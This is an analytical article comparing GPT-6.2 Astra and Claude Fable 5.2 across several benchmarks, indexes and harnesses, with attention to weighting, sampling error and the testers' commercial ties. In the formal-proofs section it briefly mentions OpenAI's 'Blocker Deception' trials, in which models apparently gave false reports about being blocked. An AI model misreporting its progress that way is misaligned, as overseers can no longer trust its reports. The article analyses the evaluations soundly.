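The method comes from education, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, treats a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty as positions on the same scale. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* also gives each benchmark a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve:

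expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should therefore score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each model, Epoch publishes the average of a range of plausible values as the score, along with a 90% interval.

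Epoch doesn't set benchmark weights by hand, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. A benchmark is most informative about a model when the benchmark's difficulty is close to the model's capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, a model whose capability rises from 169 to 174 would raise its expected score from 50% to 74% if the benchmark's slope is 0.21, or to 60% if the slope is 0.08. The first ARC-AGI and WeirdML have those slopes, respectively, but both have a difficulty of only 145.4. On the first ARC-AGI, the same improvement would raise the expected score from 99.3% to 99.8%, which is too little to separate two models reliably.

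The best models' scores are therefore the least certain. The simplified model in *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, from a result within a benchmark's sensitive range. It estimates 176, give or take 4, from a score of 95%. The real index combines many benchmarks, so its estimate for Astra should be more precise than that. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Even so, a tie at 174 means only that the available results don't separate Astra from Fable 5.2.

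Published scores for the older GPT-6 Astra differ. Lee gives 166 on Epoch's site, while Implicator gives 167 to 169. This is probably because Epoch periodically updates its data and estimates everything again. Each new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the score of every model that took the benchmark. Only the two reference models' scores stay fixed. If so, Lee's figure is an earlier estimate, and Implicator's figures are the better comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra's 174. The improvement would then be five to seven points, compared with eight using Lee's figure.

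A single scale can also hide differences between models with the same score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. It also cites earlier Epoch work that found a second dimension in the scores, which Epoch called "Claudiness". GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering despite a higher overall score, and their successors could differ in the same way.

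Mowshowitz, who also reports the tie on Epoch's index, points out that Fable's lead on the Intelligence Index depends on its effort setting. At extra-high effort instead of max, Fable 5.2 scores 62, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. The results of the two broad indexes therefore differ less than their rankings suggest.

Epoch also tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. The ECI ranks models relative to one another, so a company still has to find out whether the top model is good enough for the job.

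### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 abstract environments, similar to small puzzle games, that come without instructions. At each step, a model receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a list of legal actions. The model has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model gets 100% if it matches or beats this baseline on every level, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

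TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the day after the launch that Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra did this with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also gives Astra's score on the standard harness, along with those of two rivals. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

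| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Mowshowitz gave Fable's standard score as 79%. The difference could come from a later run or a different effort setting. Either way, Fable leads Astra, by about nine points on the lower figure and 11 on the higher.

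The two harnesses differ in what a model remembers. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. If it works out that a guard moves every third turn but doesn't write this down, it may have to rediscover the pattern a few steps later. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so the discovery is still available. When the record gets too long, the adapter also compresses earlier material to make room for more, which is called compaction.

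The choice of harness greatly affects how much reasoning a model must do at each step. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on both harnesses. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that the model solved on both harnesses.

On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost more to run at low effort ($38,166) than at max ($26,098), and its score was much worse. At low effort, the model probably took many more steps in games it couldn't solve.

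In July, before either Astra came out, OpenAI argued for retaining the reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had solved more than the first with the official harness. Developers can turn on both settings in OpenAI's models, so a test without these settings may underestimate the performance a customer would get.

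ARC Prize supports the standard harness because it gives every model the same simple interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person) should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. It now publishes and labels both kinds of score because they measure different things.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is more critical of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. The title is partly right, since the harness accounts for 37 points. But the adapter only preserves the model's own reasoning and doesn't supply any solutions. The same two settings only tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was below 15% on the official harness, so Astra's nearly perfect score also required a much stronger model.

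Fable 5.2 has no adapter score in these results, so Astra's 100% shouldn't count as a 19-point lead over it. Other evidence suggests that Claude models can also get close to the maximum with more help. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With two older Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. ARC Prize used a different set of games for GPT-6 Astra, and Schema does more than preserve a model's memory, so the result is only a rough guide to what Fable 5.2 could do.

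The adapter scores are also too close to the maximum to rank models well. Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 points with the adapter but by 20.5 points on the standard harness. In its adapter run at max effort, GPT-6 Astra already used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, so its successor had little room to improve. The standard harness is the better basis for comparing Astra with Fable, and Fable scores higher on it. The adapter result is more useful to a developer building an agent on OpenAI's models.

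### Formal proofs

Astra's narrowest win came on Autoform-Hard, a test from the evaluation company Vals AI. The test's 56 tasks require a model to write research-level mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that Astra solved 49 tasks (87.5%), while GPT-6.2 Sol and Fable 5.2 each solved 48 (85.7%).

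The deciding task was a theorem that the mathematician Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006. It concerns certain graded algebras, which are algebraic systems built up in layers. Schock (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra liefert Lean-Beweis für ein Mathe-Theorem*, explains that their Gelfand-Kirillov dimension, a measure of growth, can never be strictly between 2 and 3.

The published proof is only six pages long because it relies on three earlier results. None of them is in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, and a Lean proof can only use results that have been proved in Lean. Astra instead proved the theorem by defining a new quantity it called "capacity", which measures how much a space grows when multiplied by a fixed set of building blocks. Vals AI reviewed the code and did not find this argument in the earlier papers. The finished proof has 1,794 lines and cost $21.58.

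Astra nearly missed this win. About 47 minutes into the run, after spending roughly $8, it submitted a partial proof and reported that the task was unsolved. The benchmark requires a model to spend at least $20 before giving up, so Astra had to continue, and its complete proof passed 39 minutes later. With a lower minimum, Astra would probably have tied with Sol and Fable at 48.

The proof is much more impressive than the lead on Autoform-Hard, which barely distinguishes the three models. It shows that Astra can find an original argument when the known one is unavailable, and Lean's checker rules out plausible but faulty steps that a human reader might miss. In this run Astra also honestly reported that it was stuck, unlike in some of OpenAI's Blocker Deception trials.

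### 3D scenes

Artificial Analysis ranks Astra first on AA-3D, in which models build interactive scenes that run in a web browser. Astra has an Elo score of 1318, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 1271 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 1259. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), written a week before Astra's release, reports that the benchmark has 55 prompts and that human reviewers choose between two models' scenes without knowing which model made which.

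The standard Elo formula converts a difference in scores into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

If AA-3D uses this scale, Astra's 47-point lead means reviewers would prefer its scene to Fable's in about 57% of comparisons.

The lead is small but probably real. Fable's 95% interval on November 10 ran from 1246 to 1297, and Astra's score is above that range. If Astra's margin of error is about as wide as Fable's and the two errors are independent, the true gap is likely between 11 and 83 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52% to 62% for Astra.

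Astra is further ahead of the other Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1204 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1202 on the same November 10 leaderboard. If those scores haven't changed, Astra's scene should win about two thirds of its comparisons with either model. This result is useful for choosing a model to make browser games, but a scene can look good to a reviewer and still have code that a programmer would dislike.

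### Robotics, floor plans and research taste

OpenAI's models take the first two places on AA-Robotics, which tests how well a language model can understand, plan and act in the physical world. Astra scores 79, Sol scores 78 and Fable 5.2 scores 75. The test is still a research preview, and Artificial Analysis says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the basic tasks. The company is preparing harder ones, which could widen or reverse the gap.

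Ember-0, another benchmark, gives stronger evidence that Astra has an advantage in robotics. Mowshowitz reports that Astra scored 41% on it, compared with a previous high of 20%, and was also faster. Ember-0 is further from saturation than AA-Robotics, and a lucky run is less likely to explain a doubling of the best score than a four-point lead.

Andon Labs, which tests AI models and agents, ranks Astra first on Blueprint-Bench 2. The original Blueprint-Bench measured spatial reasoning by asking models to draw an apartment's floor plan from photographs of its rooms. The ranking is consistent with Astra's results in 3D and robotics, which also depend on spatial reasoning, but it adds little to a comparison with Fable without the size of Astra's lead.

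Astra also set a new high on TasteVal, a benchmark of "experimental research taste", or judgment about experiments, but this is the least reliable of its first-place results. Mowshowitz doubts that the name is accurate and thinks the test may be more about experimental design. He adds that the writer Gwern has noted serious problems with it, and that the score might involve some leakage, meaning Astra had information it shouldn't have had.

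### Legal work

Astra has an all-pass rate (the share of tasks completed in full) of 15.0% on Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal tasks named after the legal software company Harvey. Astra for Law, a version for legal work, reaches 20.8%, which is about 39% more tasks.

As on GDP.pdf, one missed criterion fails the whole task, so a small gain in thoroughness could explain the entire difference between the two versions. If each task had 20 independent criteria, a model with a 91% chance of meeting each one would complete about 15% of the tasks, and a model with a 92.5% chance would complete about 21%. This strict rule suits legal documents because a contract that leaves out one important clause may be useless to the client even if the rest is correct.

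OpenAI also chose this benchmark for its launch graphs. Mowshowitz observes that the best Claude and OpenAI scores are similar in most of those graphs, and that OpenAI's models reach a given score at a much lower price. Astra's legal result may therefore be more notable for its low cost than for any lead over Claude.

### Places and margins

The table compares Astra's result with that of the nearest rival from another company or, for Ember-0, with the previous record. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

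| Evaluation | GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparison | Astra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 (tied for first) | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | None |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 70.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2% | 10.9 points behind |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100% (first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 97.5% | 2.5 points ahead |
| Autoform-Hard | 49 of 56 (first) | Claude Fable 5.2, 48 of 56 | 1 task ahead |
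| AA-3D | 1318 (first) | Claude Fable 5.2, 1271 | 47 Elo points ahead |
| AA-Robotics | 79 (first) | Claude Fable 5.2, 75 | 4 points ahead |
| Ember-0 | 41% (first) | Previous record, 20% | 21 points ahead |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | First | – | – |
| TasteVal | First | – | – |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 15.0%, or 20.8% for Astra for Law | – | – |

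## Why the rankings disagree

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on the Intelligence Index, but Astra leads by 2.9 points on GDPx. Most of Astra's lead on GDPx comes from the alignment tasks, which the Intelligence Index doesn't have. Fable's lead on the Intelligence Index is probably the sum of several small advantages. Both leads are small enough that chance could have produced them.

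| | Intelligence Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of coding | 25% | 9.1% |
| Weight of factual knowledge | 20% | No separate domain |
| Weight of alignment | None | 9.1% |
| Score of the leading model | 65 | 19.3% |
| Leader's margin | Fable by 3 points | Astra by 2.9 points |

The 20% for factual knowledge consists of AA-Omniscience and the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond.

### Weights

If Astra trails Fable by 10 points in coding, it loses 2.5 points on the Intelligence Index but only 0.9 on GDPx. This difference is large, but not enough to reverse the order. If coding had the same weight on the Intelligence Index as on GDPx, Fable's 10-point coding lead would still put it about 1.5 points ahead on the Intelligence Index. Fable would need a coding lead of more than 17 points for the change in weight to put Astra first.

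The component scores make a lead that large unlikely. Artificial Analysis measured 42% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 in October and 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, which together give about 49% for the coding quarter of the index. If GPT-6.2 Astra codes as well as GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 would need about 66% to have that lead. Even combining the best October scores on each test, 46% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 67% from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, would give only 54%. FrontierCode 2.0 also appears in OpenAI's launch graphs, and Mowshowitz found that the best Claude and OpenAI scores were similar in most of those graphs.

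By the same calculation, Astra would lose first place on GDPx if software engineering made up 25% of the benchmark and Astra trailed Fable by more than about 14 points in that domain. SemiAnalysis's description of Astra as bad at software engineering doesn't rule out a gap that large, but 14 points is a lot on a benchmark where the best overall score is 19.3%.

The weight given to alignment matters more than the weight given to coding. Without the alignment domain, Astra's lead on GDPx falls to about 0.4 points. The two rankings would then hardly conflict, with the models almost level on GDPx and Fable slightly ahead on the other.

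### Factual recall and finished documents

Fable's better recall of facts helps it on the Intelligence Index, but probably not by much. A five-point lead on AA-Omniscience accuracy and on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond would be worth 0.75 index points. The lead would have to be 20 points to account for the whole three-point gap. Fable may lose some of this advantage by guessing. If it guesses as often as Fable 5.1 apparently did, Astra gains half a point on Fable for non-hallucination.

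AA-Briefcase, the simulated business project, is another likely source of Fable's lead. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led this benchmark, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Another Claude model led it in October. Part of the score is for presentation, where GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol despite better analysis, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

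GPT-6 Astra also did less work on some tasks. On GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks then in the index, it averaged 24 turns per task, while Fable 5.1 averaged 60, and its Elo score was about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that stops early saves the customer money, but it may lose comparisons with a rival that keeps improving its files. If GPT-6.2 Astra also stops early, it would do worse on AA-Briefcase than on a test with a single correct result.

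Fable's overall lead doesn't require a large advantage anywhere. The leads in this example are invented, but all of them are modest:

| Component | Fable's lead over Astra | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 points | +1.25 |
| AA-Briefcase | 100 Elo points | +0.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 5 points | +0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 5 points | +0.50 |
| CritPt | 5 points | +0.50 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | −5 points | −0.75 |
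| Total | | +2.75 |

### Difficulty

GDPx tasks are much harder than most tasks in the Intelligence Index, so Astra might be the better model for very hard problems and Fable for moderately hard ones. Kan and colleagues made a similar argument in reply to Astra's critics on Twitter.

The scores only weakly support this explanation. Fable leads on CritPt and HLE-Diamond, which are among the hardest academic tests in the index. On GDPx, Astra is barely ahead across the ten domains outside alignment, although they are as difficult as the benchmark as a whole. Difficulty may still matter in particular fields, since Astra's gains on GDPx were concentrated in science.

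### Refusals, harnesses and effort

A GDPx attempt can score zero if a safety classifier blocks it. The Intelligence Index has less content that would trigger a classifier, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the effect of blocked questions on scores as "not material". The firm also let a fallback model answer instead when it tested earlier Claude models.

A fallback model could raise Fable's index score. Each task in Terminal-Bench-Science adds about 0.2 points to the index, and 19 of the 70 tasks are in the life sciences. If safeguards blocked five of these and no fallback model answered them instead, Fable would lose about one point. But refusals don't explain why Astra leads GDPx, because OpenAI also comes first on the leaderboard that excludes the blocked domains.

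The harness is harder to rule out as a cause. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart, and Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the harness as part of the score. However, ARC-AGI-3 depends unusually heavily on what a model can remember between steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra's scores in two Artificial Analysis runs differed by only three points, but an effect of that size on every task could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

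Reasoning effort matters too, since Fable only ties Astra on the Intelligence Index at extra-high effort. Effort has a larger effect on the current index than on its predecessor. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and max effort grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. The early-November GDPx leaderboard didn't list effort levels. If SemiAnalysis ran Fable below max, that could explain part of the disagreement.

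### How changing the tests moved GPT-6 Astra in September

Artificial Analysis changed its index twice in the week after it first ranked GPT-6 Astra. These changes show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tests. The table compares GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 across four versions of the index.

| Version | Date | Main changes | GPT-6 Astra's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | September 3 | – | 61, five points behind Fable 5.1 |
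| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in, GPQA Diamond out, new weights, grading fixes | Behind Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | September 7 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced by 4.0, τ³-Banking replaced by AutomationBench-AA | 53, tied with Fable 5.1 |
| 5 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science in, three tests out, three revised | 57, apparently at least two points ahead |

The 61 comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The last position is inferred from Artificial Analysis' launch rankings for version 5, which put Opus 5.5 first with 58, GPT-6 Astra second and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55, so Fable 5.1 can't have scored much above 55. If so, the gap between the same two models shifted by about seven points in eight weeks, more than twice Fable 5.2's current lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

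The new tests were harder, so GPT-6 Astra's drop from 61 to 53 doesn't mean the model got worse. Fable 5.1 dropped even further, from 66 to 53. The new tests also took more work, and GPT-6 Astra's cost per task at max effort rose from $1.67 on version 4.1.1 to $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5.

The effect of any one change in version 4.2 is hard to isolate because Artificial Analysis made several at once. It added two tests and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the leading models had become too good to tell apart. It also gave private tests more weight, corrected the answer key for a test of long documents, and changed how it ran code in SciCode, a scientific programming test, so that slow but correct programs would no longer fail.

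GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each did better on one of the two new tests. On GDP.pdf, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, a difference worth 0.7 points at the test's 10% weight in version 4.3. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, which had a 15% weight. The rest of the change must have come from the new weights, the grading fixes or the loss of the old test, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

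The change from version 4.2 to 4.3 is easier to explain because Artificial Analysis kept the category weights and replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the index. On the new Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 59.1% to 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index. GPT-6 Astra also scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, where the next two models in the announcement scored 66.7% and 62.2%. If Fable scored below both, GPT-6 Astra gained at least another 0.3 points on it there. Replacing the two old tests also removed any lead Fable had on them.

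Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol helps check whether these swaps were enough to move scores without a rerun of the remaining tests. GPT-6 Astra led Sol by four points on version 4.2 and by six on version 4.3. On the new tests, it led by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by about 8.5 on AutomationBench-AA. Weighted at 10% and 5%, those leads account for about 2.3 points of its index lead. If the two models had scored about the same on the tests that were replaced, the swaps would explain the whole two-point increase.

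One benchmark, GDP.pdf, may have been rerun or regraded. Between the September 4 article and the one dated September 9, GPT-6 Astra's score on it fell from 33.2% to 31%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 28.2% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra's drop lowered its index score by about 0.2 points, so it can't explain why the model caught up with Fable.

Version 5 then removed SciCode, on which Fable 5.1 had scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, and GDPval-AA, on which GPT-6 Astra had scored lower than its predecessor. Both removals probably helped OpenAI relative to Fable. Fable 5.2 still leads the current index, scoring about ten points or more above Fable 5.1, so its lead probably reflects a large improvement in the model rather than a change of tests in its favor.

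### Training toward the tests

Developers can also raise a score by training for a particular benchmark. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests at the frontier. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this with private tests, whose share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.

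When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between the best open-weights model (one published for others to run) and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models may have trained them for the older public tests, or the models may be weaker at harder tasks. Version 5 changed both the tests and their difficulty, so the wider gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

Astra and Fable 5.2 show no such pattern. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable on HLE-Diamond, both public tests. Fable also leads on two private ones, CritPt and AA-Omniscience accuracy. Astra's best domain on GDPx is more open to question because all the tasks were written by one company, which also sells training material to AI labs.

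### Sampling error

A different set of 206 tasks would have given Astra and Fable slightly different scores. If every task is either passed or failed, the standard error of a score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For Astra, p is 0.193 and the standard error is 2.8 points. For Fable, p is 0.164 and the standard error is 2.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points. Astra's 2.9-point lead is smaller than that. A 95% interval runs from about 4.5 points behind Fable to 10.3 points ahead.

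This estimate assumes that the tasks are a random sample of a larger body of work, that they have equal weight and that success on one is unrelated to success on another. It is probably a little high because SemiAnalysis averages three attempts and gives partial credit in some domains, which makes task scores less variable than a single pass or fail. But the actual error could be larger than the estimate, because domains with few tasks count as much as domains with many and tasks from the same partner may resemble each other.

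Comparing the models task by task would give a better answer. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and when both models fail the same task, it says nothing about which is better. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't separate them. Suppose that Astra solved 40 of the 206 tasks and Fable solved 34, roughly in line with their scores. The uncertainty then depends on how many of these were the same tasks:

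| Solved by both | Solved only by Astra | Solved only by Fable | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33 | 27 | 3.8 points | about 52% |
| 25 | 15 | 9 | 2.4 points | about 31% |
| 34 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 points | about 3% |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the models' successes were unrelated. The second is more realistic, since both models should do better on the easier tasks. Astra's lead would be convincing only in a case like the third, where it solved every task Fable solved and six more. The GDPx site has a section for rollouts (records of individual attempts), so SemiAnalysis should have the data for this comparison.

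Astra's lead in alignment is more likely to be real than its overall lead. Astra leads that domain by 28.3 points, and the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points if the domain has an average number of tasks, about 19. This comparison slightly overstates the certainty, because the largest of 11 gaps will often be big by chance. The 0.4-point lead across the other ten domains combined is far too small to distinguish from noise.

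The same method gives each model's Intelligence Index score a standard error of about 1.5 points. This leaves out AA-Briefcase and treats every other test as pass or fail with a 50% success rate, the rate that gives the largest error. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Fable's three-point lead is 1.4 times that. This lead is stronger than Astra's on GDPx, but a different set of tasks could still reverse it. Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt together have only 110 tasks but contribute about 60% of the variance, the square of the standard error.

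These figures describe how much the scores would change with new tasks. The scores would probably change less if Artificial Analysis reran both models on the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would also reduce the error, perhaps enough to make Fable's lead on this index fairly secure.

Such uncertainty is common at these sample sizes, as Pigott's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE also showed. If two models are equally good, two independent tests will put them in opposite orders half the time. Chance alone could therefore explain why Astra and Fable switch places, and the tie on Epoch's index is consistent with this.

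### The testers' commercial interests

Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis both do business in the AI industry, and some of their partners have a stake in how models perform. Neither company sells a model that competes with Astra or Fable.

Artificial Analysis calls its work "Independent analysis of AI" on its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, which also promotes Optima, a product for building custom benchmarks, and a tool that recommends models. On November 10, a week before it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch DeepMind's benchmark for work with complex visual files. Google's best model still ranked below Anthropic's and OpenAI's on the Intelligence Index.

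Artificial Analysis (2026) also has four launch partners for its cybersecurity index: IBM, NVIDIA, the web company Vercel and the AI company Collinear AI. NVIDIA makes models that Artificial Analysis ranks and the chips that many competing models run on. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company he founded. None of these ties gives Artificial Analysis an obvious reason to prefer Fable to Astra.

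Testers also depend on developers for early access. On September 3, Artificial Analysis listed results for GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels and published an article about the model, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra's results ready on launch day. A tester needs the developer's cooperation to publish that quickly, and the developer could withhold it after a bad review. Still, the GPT-6.2 article doesn't appear to favor OpenAI, since it ranked Astra second and reported a 59% hallucination rate and no gain in coding.

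The September changes to the index also helped OpenAI's model, and the first came a day after Artificial Analysis published GPT-6 Astra's score. The firm said it had planned the changes for months but delayed them to keep the index stable during major launches. It also published the tests it replaced and the new weights. This supports the ordinary explanation that the old tests had become too easy, although longer notice would have made the timing easier to trust.

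SemiAnalysis earns money from subscriptions, and its detailed GDPx articles are for paying readers. Earlier this year, it also publicly predicted the demise of the Gemini models made by Google, one of the companies it ranks. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction was wrong. At launch, they were pleased that the GDPx ranking matched their own impressions of the models. That agreement is reassuring only if their impressions were right, and it could make a benchmark's author less likely to look for mistakes.

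Kan and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in specialist benchmarks to startups that build reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace where a model practices tasks. It needs the same things as an agentic benchmark, including realistic software, tasks and a scoring rule, so a company that can build one can easily build the other. AI labs need many environments. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that developers have to create most tasks for this training from scratch, whereas earlier training uses text from the internet.

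Fleet, which supplied all the alignment tasks in GDPx, sells such environments. Sacra's *Customers Fuel and Threaten Fleet* reports that frontier labs' purchases have driven Fleet's revenue growth, and that a few buyers can change its revenue quickly. Fleet began with custom work for banks and insurers. Sacra's *From Bespoke Environments to Benchmarks* describes simulated systems in which an agent could handle insurance claims, underwriting or compliance without touching real systems. Fleet reused parts of this work when AI labs began buying environments in volume.

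Healthcare and insurance tasks also accounted for much of Astra's gain in alignment. A lab that had bought similar environments could train a model to ask for permission and protect personal data in this kind of setting without seeing a GDPx task. The model would have learned the behavior, but its score might overstate how well it behaves in unfamiliar settings. This possibility is not evidence that OpenAI bought environments from Fleet or that any lab trained on the test. Anthropic could have bought the same environments, and then they would not explain the gap. SemiAnalysis could settle much of the question by publishing which partners sell to which labs and whether those partners keep the GDPx tasks separate from the ones they sell.
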